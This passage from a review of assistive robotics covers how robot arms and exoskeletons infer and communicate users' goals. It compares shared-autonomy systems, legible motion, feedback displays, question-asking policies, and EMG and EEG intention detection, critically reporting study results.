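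On unfamiliar tasks, participants had to steer throughout their first attempt. By the third attempt, the robot had its own programs, participants steered less, and every attempt succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS. But participants repeated these tasks only with the particle filter, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Participants complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs", and eight ranked it last, even though they could tell it their goal aloud. They said CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Both systems did much better in their developers' studies. In a 14-person study by Zhou and colleagues, SAPS reached up to 77.4% success on a real robot, compared with 34.5% for unaided steering and 8.3% for the model alone. Fu and colleagues ran CASPER with a different language model and a different robot, which may explain part of the gap. A likelier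 reason for the complaints is that CASPER has to ask about a wrong guess, whereas the particle filter only nudges the hand slightly the wrong way.

The experimenters also put printed markers on the objects so that the robot could identify them reliably. The study therefore tested how well the robot inferred goals, but not how often it would have missed the glasses without the markers.

### Assistron: the user names the goal

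*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the inference by having the user say what they want. The system passes the spoken instruction to π0.5, a general vision-language-action model used without further training. The model usually moves the robot towards the right object but often fails on contact. A small neural network therefore checks images from the robot's wrist camera for signs that the gripper is about to grasp or release something. When it detects these signs and the model is also about to move the gripper, the robot prompts the user to take over with the joystick. The user can also take over at any time by moving the joystick.

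While the user steers, the robot treats the command as a noisy measurement of the movement the user wants:

P(movement | command) ∝ P(command | movement) × P(movement)

The last term comes from the model and favours movements that make sense for the task. The robot looks for a movement that is both plausible and close to the command, so it avoids averaging two incompatible routes. In a drawer task, this produced shorter paths than linear blending or unaided steering (p < 0.05).

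Seventeen able-bodied novices had up to seven minutes to rearrange objects on a table to match a picture. The task had five subtasks, such as putting a pen in a cup. Participants completed 91.3% of the subtasks with Assistron, 96.3% with the joystick alone and 13.7% with the model alone. Assistron took slightly longer than the joystick (324.5 seconds compared with 305.9), but participants were steering or speaking for only 56.5% of that time. They reported less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick (p < 0.001), but trusted Assistron less and were less satisfied that it did what they wanted.

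People who were slower with the joystick tended to save more time with Assistron (r = 0.76). Part of this is automatic, because a slower joystick time makes the calculated saving larger, so the result is less encouraging for users with impairments than the correlation alone suggests.

The model does not always follow spoken instructions. In one run, the user told the robot to put a grape in a drawer it had opened, but it stayed at the drawer until the user steered it away. Song and colleagues note that joystick corrections cannot reliably fix a serious misunderstanding like this. Some of the people who most need an assistive arm cannot speak, such as Henry, the man who steered a mobile robot with his head.

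### Naming the purpose as well as the action

Knowing that someone is picking up an apple doesn't reveal whether they want it on a plate or in a basket. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model called VIM to describe both the current action and its larger purpose, which they call the mission. VIM writes its answers in ordinary language rather than choosing them from a list.

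VIM's training data came from 6,600 robot recordings from 11 sources. Other AI models divided the recordings into 13,653 actions and 9,702 missions, and people checked about half of the recordings. VIM receives four images from each camera and a list of the actions already completed. Jia and colleagues held back 550 recordings for testing and scored how similar VIM's descriptions were to the correct ones, with identical sentences scoring 1. VIM averaged 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for missions. The best scores among six other models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna, were 0.581 for actions and 0.564 for missions. When neither the action nor the mission label had appeared in training, VIM's scores fell to 0.726 and 0.717.

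VIM scored 0.776 for both at the start of an action, before the user had moved, and only about 0.85 after 95% of the action. It therefore seems to rely mostly on the scene and earlier events, and relatively little on the user's current movement. This makes early help possible, but it also means that the predictions largely reflect what people usually do in such scenes.

In five tasks on a real arm, the user started by steering, VIM suggested a mission, and a vision-language-action model finished the task if the user approved. Users spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o made the suggestions, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. VIM took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per prediction, while the other two took 1.9 to 3.5 seconds. But the model that moved the arm had trained on at least 100 demonstrations of each task, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot could carry out every mission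 VIM might suggest. VIM also provides no reliable measure of its confidence, so the user has to check every suggestion.

### GUIDER: looking for anything the gripper can hold

A robot can also infer what a user wants without a list of possible goals. GUIDER, which Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation*, first estimates which part of a room the user is driving the robot towards by scoring each cell of a map. Once the robot arrives, GUIDER scans the scene, picks out regions that stand out visually and checks whether the gripper could hold them. It then raises or lowers each region's score according to the hand's distance, speed and acceleration. In 25 simulated trials with five people, GUIDER usually kept to the correct prediction for longer than two existing methods. When the shape of the objects limited which ones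 the gripper could hold, GUIDER typically settled on the right one 23.6 seconds before the end, compared with 7.8 seconds for a method that forecasts the hand's path.

*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) tested the second stage on recordings of one person steering a real arm to make tea, fetch medicine and pack belongings. It also changed the candidates from whole objects to regions the gripper could grasp, such as the handle of a jug. The right region was among the candidates in all 20 steps. On average, GUIDER settled on it after 3.7 seconds, 49.6 seconds before the person first tried to grasp it. From then on, the prediction was correct 96.4% of the time, but only 67.4% in one step with small, similar tea bags.

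GUIDER would probably find the missing glasses, since it needs no name for them. But to reduce camera noise, Kenny and colleagues discard everything less than 1 to 3 centimetres above the table, so GUIDER would miss a bank card lying flat. It also predicts what the user will grasp, but not what they will do with it. In *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose adding a vision-language model that would favour objects relevant to a stated task, but they report no results.

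The latest version, *GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026), uses a neural network to detect from three seconds of motion that the user has switched goals. GUIDER then gives less weight to the goal it had previously rated most likely. The network was trained on 175,000 simulated movements in which a language model chose the new targets. On simulated test data, it detected 96.9% of switches while driving and 99.1% while reaching, each within half a second. On 20 recordings from a real arm, the new version settled on the right grasp 1.73 seconds earlier on average. The robot did not assist anyone in either GUIDER study on real recordings, so neither tested whether these predictions lead to better help.

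### When common sense does not fit the user

Methods based on language and vision-language models favour what most people would do. Someone who cannot lean forward might want a cup on a stack of books so that the straw reaches their mouth, but a model is more likely to suggest the table. In the particle filter, the language model proposes an unusual goal once or not at all, so the robot tends to drop it. The man who used a robot at home to photograph his aquarium would probably have had to steer it himself. The history of completed and rejected goals could gradually make the suggestions more personal, but Fu and colleagues' participants used the system too briefly to show whether it does.

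Delays and wrong suggestions may also affect disabled users differently from the volunteers in these studies. GUIDER needs almost five seconds to analyse a scene, a small part of the roughly 53 seconds Kenny and colleagues' operator took to attempt a grasp. For someone who steers even more slowly, that delay may hardly matter. Wrong suggestions could be a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues' participants rejected them with a key on a separate keyboard, but a person using a sip-and-puff switch may have to stop steering to reject one. Liu and colleagues and Song and colleagues tested only able-bodied people, and both groups say that studies with disabled users are a necessary next step.

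## Showing the user what the robot believes, and asking when unsure

A user may keep doing most of the work even after the robot has correctly inferred their goal. Suppose the robot on the example table has worked out that the user wants a tissue, and the hand is moving straight ahead. That movement also brings the hand closer to the cup, so the user can't tell what the robot has inferred and keeps steering to be safe. If the robot has wrongly settled on the cup, the user can't tell that either, and corrects the mistake only when the hand turns the wrong way. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems and proposes that the robot show its guess by how it moves.

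### Movement that gives the guess away

Legible motion lets an observer tell the robot's goal quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes it from predictable motion, which an observer who already knew the goal would expect. A straight reach is predictable, but when two objects lie in similar directions, an observer can't easily tell which one the robot is reaching for. Bending the reach away from the other object makes the goal clearer, though the motion becomes less predictable.

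*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard score for a whole path:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The probability is the one an observer would assign, and the weight f(t) is larger early on, so a path scores well if it gives the goal away soon. In shared autonomy the robot cannot plan a whole path in advance, because the user may push the stick at any moment. Liu and colleagues therefore score one step at a time. They take the exponential user model and calculate how likely a person with each goal would be to make the movement that the robot is considering:

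legibility of a step = ln P(step | inferred goal) − ln P(step | rival goal that best explains it)

The robot picks the step with the highest value of

λ × legibility − distance left to the inferred goal

where λ sets how much legibility counts. With λ = 0, the robot simply heads for the goal.

On the example table, the cup and the tissues are both 5 decimetres from the hand at (0,0). So with a precision of 1, the legibility of a step towards the tissues is the remaining distance to the cup minus the remaining distance to the tissues.

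| Step of one decimetre from (0,0) | Distance left to tissues | Distance left to cup | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Directly towards the tissues | 4.00 | 4.82 | 0.8 |
| 60 degrees to the right | 4.10 | 5.21 | 1.1 |

Moving straight ahead helps with both goals but doesn't reveal the robot's guess. With λ = 1, the best step is about 60 degrees to the right, past the tissues at 37 degrees. This reveals the guess most clearly of the three steps, but if the user wants the cup, it leaves the hand almost 10 cm further from it than a step straight ahead would. On average distance alone, the 60-degree step is better than going straight ahead only if the robot is more than 87% sure that the user wants the tissues, while a step directly towards the tissues is better above 70%. This comparison leaves out the main benefit of revealing the guess, which is that the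 user can stop steering if it is right and correct it early if it is wrong.

### Does legible help work?

Liu and colleagues first tested the method with 20 people who steered a dot on a screen towards one of two targets placed close together. The program paused halfway through each trial so that participants could report whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

With ordinary assistance, participants thought the robot had understood them in 38% of trials and correctly named its inferred target in 54%. In the legible conditions, both figures rose to 96% with λ = 5 and 99% with λ = 10. Participants also steered less in both legible conditions (p < 0.001). λ = 10 looked the most intuitive, but some participants found it too assertive and preferred λ = 5.

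Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, five times with each kind of help. Legible assistance reduced their steering effort by 27% (p = 0.004) and raised the average intuitiveness rating from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, but reaching took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The extra time seems worthwhile for someone who finds every push tiring. Liu and colleagues did not pause the real arm to ask participants what they thought it was doing, so the evidence that people read its guess correctly comes from the on-screen test.

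The system also adjusts how control is split between the user and the robot. The user's command normally counts for 60% of the movement, but this falls to 20% when the robot is certain of the goal and close to it. If the user lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely, however unsure it is. This is convenient if the user has seen that the robot's guess is right, but risky if the user has stopped to rest. Liu and colleagues did not test confident wrong guesses, and they acknowledge that assertive movement could make such guesses harder to override.

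Exaggerating a robot's motion to show its goal works only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the robot's path could depart from what people would expect. Exaggeration within that limit made the motion significantly more legible, but going beyond it confused observers and made them less confident about the robot's goal.

### Showing the guess or saying it aloud

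A robot can also state its guess outright. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared four ways of doing this while keeping the goal inference and the blending rule the same:

- A sparse visual display drew a box around the likeliest object on a tablet.
- A rich visual display drew boxes around all the candidates, with names and confidence scores.
- Sparse speech named the new object whenever the guess changed.
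- Rich speech read out every candidate above 40%, with its confidence score.

Twenty-five people, with an average age of 28, tried each of the four kinds of feedback while steering the robot to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. They also steered without help, and with help but no feedback. Belsare and colleagues measured agreement as the share of time in which the robot's predicted goal matched the one the task required. All four kinds of feedback improved agreement compared with help without feedback (p < 0.05), and none was significantly better than the others.

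The study measured corrections by counting how often the predicted goal changed during a trial. It changed less often with all four versions than with silent assistance (p < 0.01). The two visual displays produced the largest reductions, followed by speech, but the differences between the four were not significant. This measure is indirect, because it doesn't count cases where a user pushes hard against the robot without changing its guess. Still, since the controller was the same throughout, the reduction must have come from how people steered once they knew the guess.

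Participants' preferences varied much more than their performance:

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Steering without help | 4% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse speech | 12% | 16% |
| Rich speech | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |

Rich speech was the most distracting, especially when the robot kept changing its mind. One participant said it was "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". In the sorting task, where the table was cluttered, another ignored the labels and numbers on the rich display. Some people liked sparse speech because they could keep their eyes on the objects. Only the sparse visual display significantly increased trust over silent assistance, and only in the sorting task.

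Belsare and colleagues conclude that showing the inferred goal is enough for good coordination, but an earlier experiment suggests that it may not be enough to get people to let the robot move without their input. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people grasp objects with a robot arm while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which overlay images on the real scene. One group saw no cues, another saw a sphere around the inferred object, and a third also saw the path the robot planned to take. The groups gave no input for 33%, 39% and 58% of the movement. Only the group that saw both the goal and the path differed significantly from the group without cues (p = 0.010).

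These findings are compatible. A user who knows the robot's goal can tell whether it needs correcting, but may still be alarmed if it takes a strange route to the right object. Brooks and Szafir give the example of an arm that briefly moves away from the object because of a joint limit, which could make a user doubt that the robot has the right goal.

### When doing nothing becomes an answer

Users steer differently when they can see the robot's guess, so their steering means something different. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which the robot displayed its belief in each goal as a percentage. When the percentages were visible, the 25 people in the online study were more likely to leave the robot in control, and the 10 people who used a real arm steered less (both p < 0.005).

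Hoegerman and colleagues changed the user model to match. In the new model, the cost of a push towards a goal is

change in distance to the goal + displayed belief in the goal × size of the push

Without a display, the belief is replaced by 1. A person has little reason to push if they see that the robot is confident in the right goal, but a strong reason if they see a wrong guess. In a simplified example, the display shows 80% for the tissues and 20% for the cup, and the user can either do nothing or push one decimetre towards their goal. With β = 1, doing nothing raises the belief in the tissues to 85%, whereas without the display it would stay at 80%. In a further study, a robot that both showed its belief and used the new model outperformed robots that did only one of these.

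Treating silence as agreement could spare users many pushes, but it works only if they can object. Someone waiting for a spasm to pass would seem to be agreeing with the robot. A designer could reduce this risk by measuring how long each user normally pauses and counting only longer silences as agreement.

### When a question is worth its cost

If the robot remains unsure, it can ask. Suppose, as in the earlier example of teaching the robot, that fetching the right object saves the user 4 units of effort and fetching the wrong one adds 6. If the robot is 84% sure about the tissues, fetching them gains

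0.84 × 4 − 0.16 × 6 = 2.4

If answering a question takes 1 unit of effort and the answer is always right, asking gains 4 − 1 = 3, so the robot should ask. If answering takes 3 units, asking gains only 1, and the robot should fetch the tissues. In general, if answering takes c units, asking beats fetching when the robot's confidence is below 1 − c/10. If the robot misunderstands one answer in ten, a question that takes 1 unit of effort gains 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 2, which is again worse than fetching.

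Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a system called BALI that decides when to ask while a person and a robot take turns cooking. The person states a loose preference, such as "something healthy", and starts work. A language model combines this preference with the person's actions to propose possible dishes and score them. BALI asks a question when

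entropy of the belief > interruption cost × ln(number of possible goals)

The logarithm on the right is the maximum entropy, reached when all goals are equally likely. The robot asks when the entropy, as a fraction of this maximum, exceeds the interruption cost. With two goals, the fraction is 1 when their probabilities are 50% and 50%, and 0.63 when they are 84% and 16%. This threshold is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which makes the robot less likely to ask several questions in a row.

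BALI chooses a question by estimating how much uncertainty would remain, averaged over the possible answers. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait, but useless if they are two kinds of soup. The rule for when to ask depends only on uncertainty and time, not on how bad a mistake would be, although a household robot should ask more readily about two medicines than about two pasta sauces.

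### What BALI's questions achieved

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, in which the simulated person made one of 30 recipes. The robot had a list of all 30 in the closed test, but had to propose the dishes itself in the open test. The table shows the average number of unnecessary steps per session and how often the robot's top guess was correct. The ranges for the open test cover results from a small and a large language model.

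| Test | Extra steps without questions | Extra steps with questions | Correct without questions | Correct with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 4.90 | 3.12–4.10 | 57.5% | 75.2–78.9% |
| Closed, list of recipes | 1.92 | 1.64 | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Closed, list and known ways to cook each recipe | 0.12 | 0 | 68.4% | 95.0% |

BALI asked about 1.9 questions per session in the open test and 1.2 in the closed test, where the cooking methods were known. In the open test, methods that used only language or only actions took 11 to 14 extra steps. Combining language and actions therefore helped more than asking questions did. In the closed test, questions barely improved the robot's guesses until it also had detailed records of how people could make each dish. This is probably because an answer such as "in a bowl" is useful only if the robot knows which recipes need a bowl.

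The real-robot test had three sessions with members of the research group who had not worked on the project. They used mock ingredients and said aloud what they were doing, so the robot didn't have to recognise their actions. In one session the robot asked whether the person would use a pan or a bowl, correctly switched to helping with a salad, and then added oil that the person didn't want. In another it started blending a smoothie too early. Each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute. The sessions show that the system can run on a robot, but not that it saves people effort.

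### People with little speech, energy or attention to spare

Displays and questions return some of the work to the user. A spoken question is no use to someone who cannot reply, and a screen is a burden for someone who has trouble turning their head. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports that users of two adaptive assistive systems found it less work when they didn't have to coordinate with the robot explicitly, but only when the robot adapted as they expected. When the robot did not adapt, users made up for its fixed behaviour themselves.

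A robot can demand less attention by prompting the user only when the possible routes divide. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) combines a headset display with a wristband that squeezes and vibrates. For each goal, the robot calculates how much worse its planned movement is than the best movement for that goal. It then averages these losses, weighting each by the probability it gives that goal, and the wristband prompts the user when the average passes a threshold. If we measure the loss in distance on the example table, a step straight ahead from (0,0) loses 0.24 decimetres on average. At (0,4), where the pulls towards the cup and the tissues cancel, standing still loses 1 decimetre. With a threshold of 0.5 decimetres, the user could look away at the start and would feel a prompt at (0,4) to push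 left or right.

Ten people tried the system while playing a computer game that divided their attention. With the display and wristband together, they spent less time steering and taught the robot more efficiently than with either alone or with an ordinary screen (p < 0.01). The display alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the ordinary screen. Several participants found the headset uncomfortable, so a wristband with a small screen might suit daily use better. Users don't need to speak, but they still have to feel the vibration and push in response.

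Another approach is to give questions an explicit price. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, limit how many questions a household robot may ask and score it by

accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every second step scores 0.6, the same as one that never asks and is right 60% of the time. In simulations over several days, robots that could ask scored better than robots that could not. But the scoring formula penalizes every question equally, no matter who answers it.

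In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) measured the workload of answering a robot's questions. They sent questions from a simulated feeding robot to 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who imitated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Some questions were multiple-choice, some asked people to draw a box around a piece of food, and some were open-ended. Participants often had another task to do at the same time. The group with real or imitated limitations reported a slightly but significantly higher workload than the group without, 0.40 compared with 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

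Banerjee and colleagues used these answers to predict the workload of each new question from its type and the questions before it. Their robot asks only when the possible benefit of a better action exceeds the predicted workload times a weight. In a test with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, it picked up food 26% more successfully than a robot that never asked, and raised workload 47% less than one that always asked.

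Asking fewer questions can also make a robot's help worse. In simulation, the robot asked about 87% of foods when it used the workload predictions for people without limitations, but only 33% when it used those for people with limitations. Its average success per attempt fell from 67% to 34%. The participant with multiple sclerosis might have preferred more questions and better help, since they rated the effort as low even when the robot always asked. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this person was used to asking for help every day. A robot that relied on the group average could therefore ask this user too little, so it would be better to let each user set how often it asks.

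## Rehabilitation robots and prostheses: detecting intended movement

A robot strapped to someone's arm has to respond too quickly to ask the wearer what they want. If the wearer starts to lift a cup and the motor responds half a second later, the robot holds back the arm it should be helping. Its main problem is intention detection, which means using muscle, brain, force or motion signals to determine whether the person is trying to move, in which direction and how hard. Unlike a wheelchair-mounted arm, which has to infer which object its user wants, a powered brace, or exoskeleton, may not need to identify the cup, because it moves along with a limb that the wearer is already steering.

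### From a muscle to a motor

Surface electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to detect the small electrical signals that muscles produce when they contract. EMG was the most common signal in the 93 studies that Gantenbein, Dittli and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Intention Detection Strategies for Robotic Upper-Limb Orthoses*. An orthosis is a device worn on a limb to support or move it.

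EMG lets the robot detect an intended movement early, because a muscle's electrical activity begins about 10 to 100 milliseconds before its force, according to *Myoelectric Control for Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (Costanzi, Dimo and colleagues, 2026). The delay varies with the muscle, the posture and fatigue, and after an injury it may be longer or differ between the two arms. Force can also outlast the electrical signal when a muscle relaxes, so a robot that follows the signal too closely may withdraw its help too soon.

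Costanzi and colleagues divide the path from muscle to motor into three parts. A decoder estimates what the wearer is trying to do, such as how much torque (turning force) they are producing at the elbow. A shaper turns this estimate into a target for the robot, and so determines how much help the wearer gets. A controller then drives the motor to meet the target.

The simplest shaper multiplies the wearer's estimated torque by a fixed gain g:

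robot's torque = g × wearer's torque

The robot's share of the work is then g ÷ (1 + g). Suppose holding a bag takes 12 newton-metres (N·m) at the elbow. With g = 1, the wearer and the robot each supply 6 N·m. With g = 2, the wearer supplies 4 N·m and the robot supplies 8 N·m.

A person who can produce only 2 N·m would need g = 5, which means the robot does 83% of the work. That may not be safe. One study that Costanzi and colleagues discuss found that the arm and robot could become unstable together when the robot's share approached half. Another found smooth movement at about 55% but could not test higher levels. Delays are a plausible cause of the instability. If the robot helps too much, the wearer relaxes, the help drops a moment later, and the wearer has to tense up again. Simple amplification may therefore not work for the people with the least strength.

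Other shapers avoid some of these problems. One uses the muscle signal to estimate how heavy the load is and then carries the weight. This approach has remained stable in slow tasks even when the robot did nearly all the work. Another raises or lowers the robot's force according to the wearer's effort, so the wearer can relax once the bag is in place, but it is too slow for quick movements. Costanzi and colleagues found that designers mostly tune the shaper by trial and error and rarely report what share of the work the robot does. Two exoskeletons with equally accurate decoders can therefore feel very different to wear, and the published results usually don't explain why.

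Many machine-learning decoders predict the angle of a joint from muscle activity. But lifting a full cup takes more muscle activity than lifting an empty one to the same height, so a decoder trained with empty cups could mistake the extra effort for a larger movement. Costanzi and colleagues recommend decoding force or torque instead when loads vary.

EMG signals also change when electrodes shift, skin sweats or muscles tire. After a stroke, the signals may be weak, or neighbouring muscles may contract together. Gantenbein and colleagues report one system that recognised six hand states with 96.4% accuracy in six people without impairments, and another that was 40% accurate in one person who had had a stroke. A third system, which distinguished only three states, reached 84.7% in nine stroke patients. Spinal cord injury can leave very faint signals, though dense sets of electrodes can still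 detect usable signals in some people with complete paralysis, such as the man who controlled a Stretch robot at home. Amputation above the elbow removes the forearm muscles that once moved the hand, so the wearer has to control a prosthetic hand with muscles that originally did something else. People can learn these unnatural pairings of muscle and movement with practice, and a prosthesis has no natural arm movement to interfere with.

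### Starting and stopping by imagined movement

A person who cannot contract a muscle may still be able to imagine moving. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone imagines moving an arm, rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles per second weaken over the areas that control movement, and a program can learn to recognise the change.

EEG needs no working muscles, but it is slow and unreliable. Gantenbein and colleagues cite an estimate that brain-computer interfaces fail to read the intended state in about 20% of people. The brain-controlled orthoses in their review could distinguish only two states, such as "open" and "close", and a command typically took 2 to 10 seconds.

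Intended movement is harder to detect once an exoskeleton starts moving, because the brain responds to the feeling of the moving arm and the machine adds electrical noise. In *Characterizing the onset and offset of motor imagery during passive arm movements*, Mitra, Racz and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain activity of ten healthy people while an exoskeleton moved their relaxed arms. Their program distinguished rest from the start of imagined movement 60.7% of the time, and continued imagining from stopping 66.6% of the time. Both results were above the 54.4% threshold for better-than-chance accuracy.

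In a follow-up, *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Mitra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), eight healthy people used these signals to control the exoskeleton live. When a light turned green, they imagined moving their right arm, and the exoskeleton began a reach if it detected this within five seconds. They kept imagining the movement until their hand was near a foam target, then imagined stopping. Separate decoders detected the start and the stop, each checking the latest second of EEG 16 times a second.

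The robot detected 61.5% of starts, on average about a second after the light. When it had started, it detected 64.5% of stops. It detected both in only about 40% of trials. Even this may overstate its performance, because every trial called for a start. A decoder that always output "start" would have detected 100% of starts, so the start-detection rate doesn't measure how often the robot would move a resting person's arm. A stop also counted as a success wherever the hand ended up, and Mitra and colleagues leave stopping accuracy to future work.

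Mitra and colleagues found one cause of the errors. Brain signals drift from day to day, so the program compared each new signal with a running average. But that average came only from periods when people were imagining a start or a stop, which made those signals look ordinary. The researchers reanalysed the recordings using an average from the quiet period before each trial. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.87 for starts and from 0.62 to 0.83 for stops. They have not yet tested the correction in live control.

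Another approach compensates for a poor brain signal with the kind of help used in shared autonomy. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) pairs a wearable EEG system with an AI program that helps infer what the user is trying to do. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the copilot improved cursor control fourfold for a participant with paraplegia, who could also do tasks with a robot arm that were impossible without the copilot. One task was moving four blocks, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). The result is promising for people who need help moving objects, but the approach is less clearly useful for therapy, because a copilot could complete the movement even if the patient's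 own signal were poor.

### Reading force and motion

Force sensors between the limb and the robot measure how hard the wearer is pushing and in which direction. They are easy to build into a device, but they respond later than EMG because the muscle has to produce force first. In one experiment that Gantenbein and colleagues describe, muscle signals revealed a grip 190 to 290 milliseconds before the pressure on the thumb rose. Force sensors also require the wearer to have some remaining strength, and those that measure fingertip pressure don't work for someone who has lost a hand. A spasm also registers as a push. In two small studies of hand orthoses that closed when fingertip pressure passed a threshold, the false-positive rate was 9.9% for three people with spinal cord injuries and 6.9% for three without.

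Motion sensors avoid most of the trouble with electrodes. *A Task-Agnostic Control Strategy for Dynamic Assistance with Pneumatically Actuated Soft Exosuits* (Sepehri, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for soft, air-powered wrist supports that uses motion alone. It uses a model to estimate how much torque the wrist and device need for a movement, and supplies a fixed fraction of it. Fitting the model to a new wearer takes 140 seconds of data. On a test rig, the controller reduced activity in the main wrist muscles of unimpaired users by up to 47%.

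This method requires the wearer to move first, so it does not help someone whose wrist stays still. It can also become unstable if the model overestimates the joint's stiffness. Sepehri and colleagues suggest fitting the model while the wearer is relaxed, because tensing the muscles later would only make the joint stiffer and the system more stable. This is reasonable for a healthy wrist, but a person with spasticity may be unable to relax for the measurement. If their muscles loosen later, the robot will push too hard.

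Patients may still like motion control when it works. Gantenbein and colleagues describe a study in which 11 stroke patients opened and closed a hand orthosis either with a button or by turning the hand quickly. Turning the hand was faster than using the button, but it was less reliable and took more practice. Five of the patients said they would prefer turning the hand if it worked more reliably.

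### Predicting a step before the heel lifts

To assist walking, a robot has to predict which leg the user is about to move and how far. *DCAF-Net* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this using sensor data from the 300 milliseconds before the heel leaves the ground. Eight stroke patients and three healthy people wore muscle and motion sensors on both calves and each took 200 steps of 20 or 40 centimetres with the left or right leg. A neural network trained on each person's data predicted which of the four kinds of step was coming with 97.19% accuracy for the patients and 93.56% for the healthy people.

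For the patients, muscle signals alone gave about 69% and motion alone about 57%, so the two signals seem to complement each other. But the combined figure is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues cut each 300-millisecond recording into three overlapping pieces and describe dividing the pieces, rather than the steps, into training and test data. If pieces of the same step ended up in both, the network was partly recognising steps it had already seen. The participants were also following spoken instructions, and no exoskeleton acted on the predictions. Movement would be harder to predict in a patient who hesitates or changes their mind halfway through a step.

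### Giving only the help that is missing

Detecting an attempt to move doesn't settle how much the robot should do. In assist-as-needed control, the robot provides only the help a patient lacks, so that the patient keeps working. An older way to do this is to set a path for the arm and push harder the further the arm strays from it. Another is to estimate the patient's strength. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability*, use a rule that in simplified form is

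robot's torque = max(0, torque the movement needs − κ × patient's capability)

Capability is the torque the patient can reliably produce at the moment, and κ is the fraction of it they must use before the robot helps. Li and colleagues fix κ at 0.5. If a lift needs 10 N·m and the patient can produce 12, the patient supplies 6 and the robot adds 4. If fatigue cuts the patient's capability to 8, the robot adds 6. A patient who can produce 20 or more gets no help with this lift. Unlike a fixed gain, this rule gives more help to a weaker person.

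### Too weak, or aiming lower?

Suppose the robot expects a patient to lift their hand to a high shelf, and the hand stops halfway. The patient may be too weak to go further, or may want something from a lower shelf. The arm's path looks the same in both cases. If the robot assumes weakness when the patient wants the lower shelf, it pushes their hand too far. But if it accepts the lower shelf as the goal when the patient is too weak to reach the higher one, it withholds the help they need.

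Li and colleagues use different evidence to detect changes in what the patient intends and what the patient can do. A steady push against the robot's guidance suggests that the patient wants to go somewhere else, while a mismatch between muscle activity and torque suggests a change in capability. For example, if the patient's estimated maximum torque is 20 N·m, half-active muscles should produce 10 N·m. If the arm produces only 6 N·m, the estimate should fall towards 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 N·m.

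The controller weighs these two kinds of evidence and calculates a number between 0 and 1, which Li and colleagues call a gate. When the gate is near 1, the robot mostly updates its estimate of where the patient is aiming, and when it is near 0, the robot mostly updates its estimate of the patient's strength. At 0.5 it partly updates both, which makes sense when a tired patient also chooses a lower shelf.

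Nine healthy people tested the method by reaching for low, middle and high targets with no weight, a light weight or a heavy weight on the wrist. The robot started each time from the path to the middle target. It had no information about the actual target or the added weight, so a loaded arm looked like a weaker one.

The gate's value mostly changed as intended. It averaged 0.49 with the middle target and no weight, fell to about 0.4 when a weight was added, and rose to about 0.6 with a low or high target and no weight. The arm deviated from the robot's planned path by about 1 degree on average, compared with 2.3 degrees without the gate and 7.3 degrees with a controller that only corrected deviations from a fixed path. Both versions that estimated intention and capability were significantly better than the fixed-path controller (p ≤ 0.004), but they did not differ significantly from each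 other. The study therefore provides stronger evidence for estimating both quantities than for using the gate.

These errors are also a poor test of whether the robot correctly inferred the person's aim. The robot moved its planned path to follow the arm, so the errors could have been small even if it had mistaken weakness for a new aim. The order of its inferred endpoints is better evidence, and it was correct (low, middle, high) under every weight.

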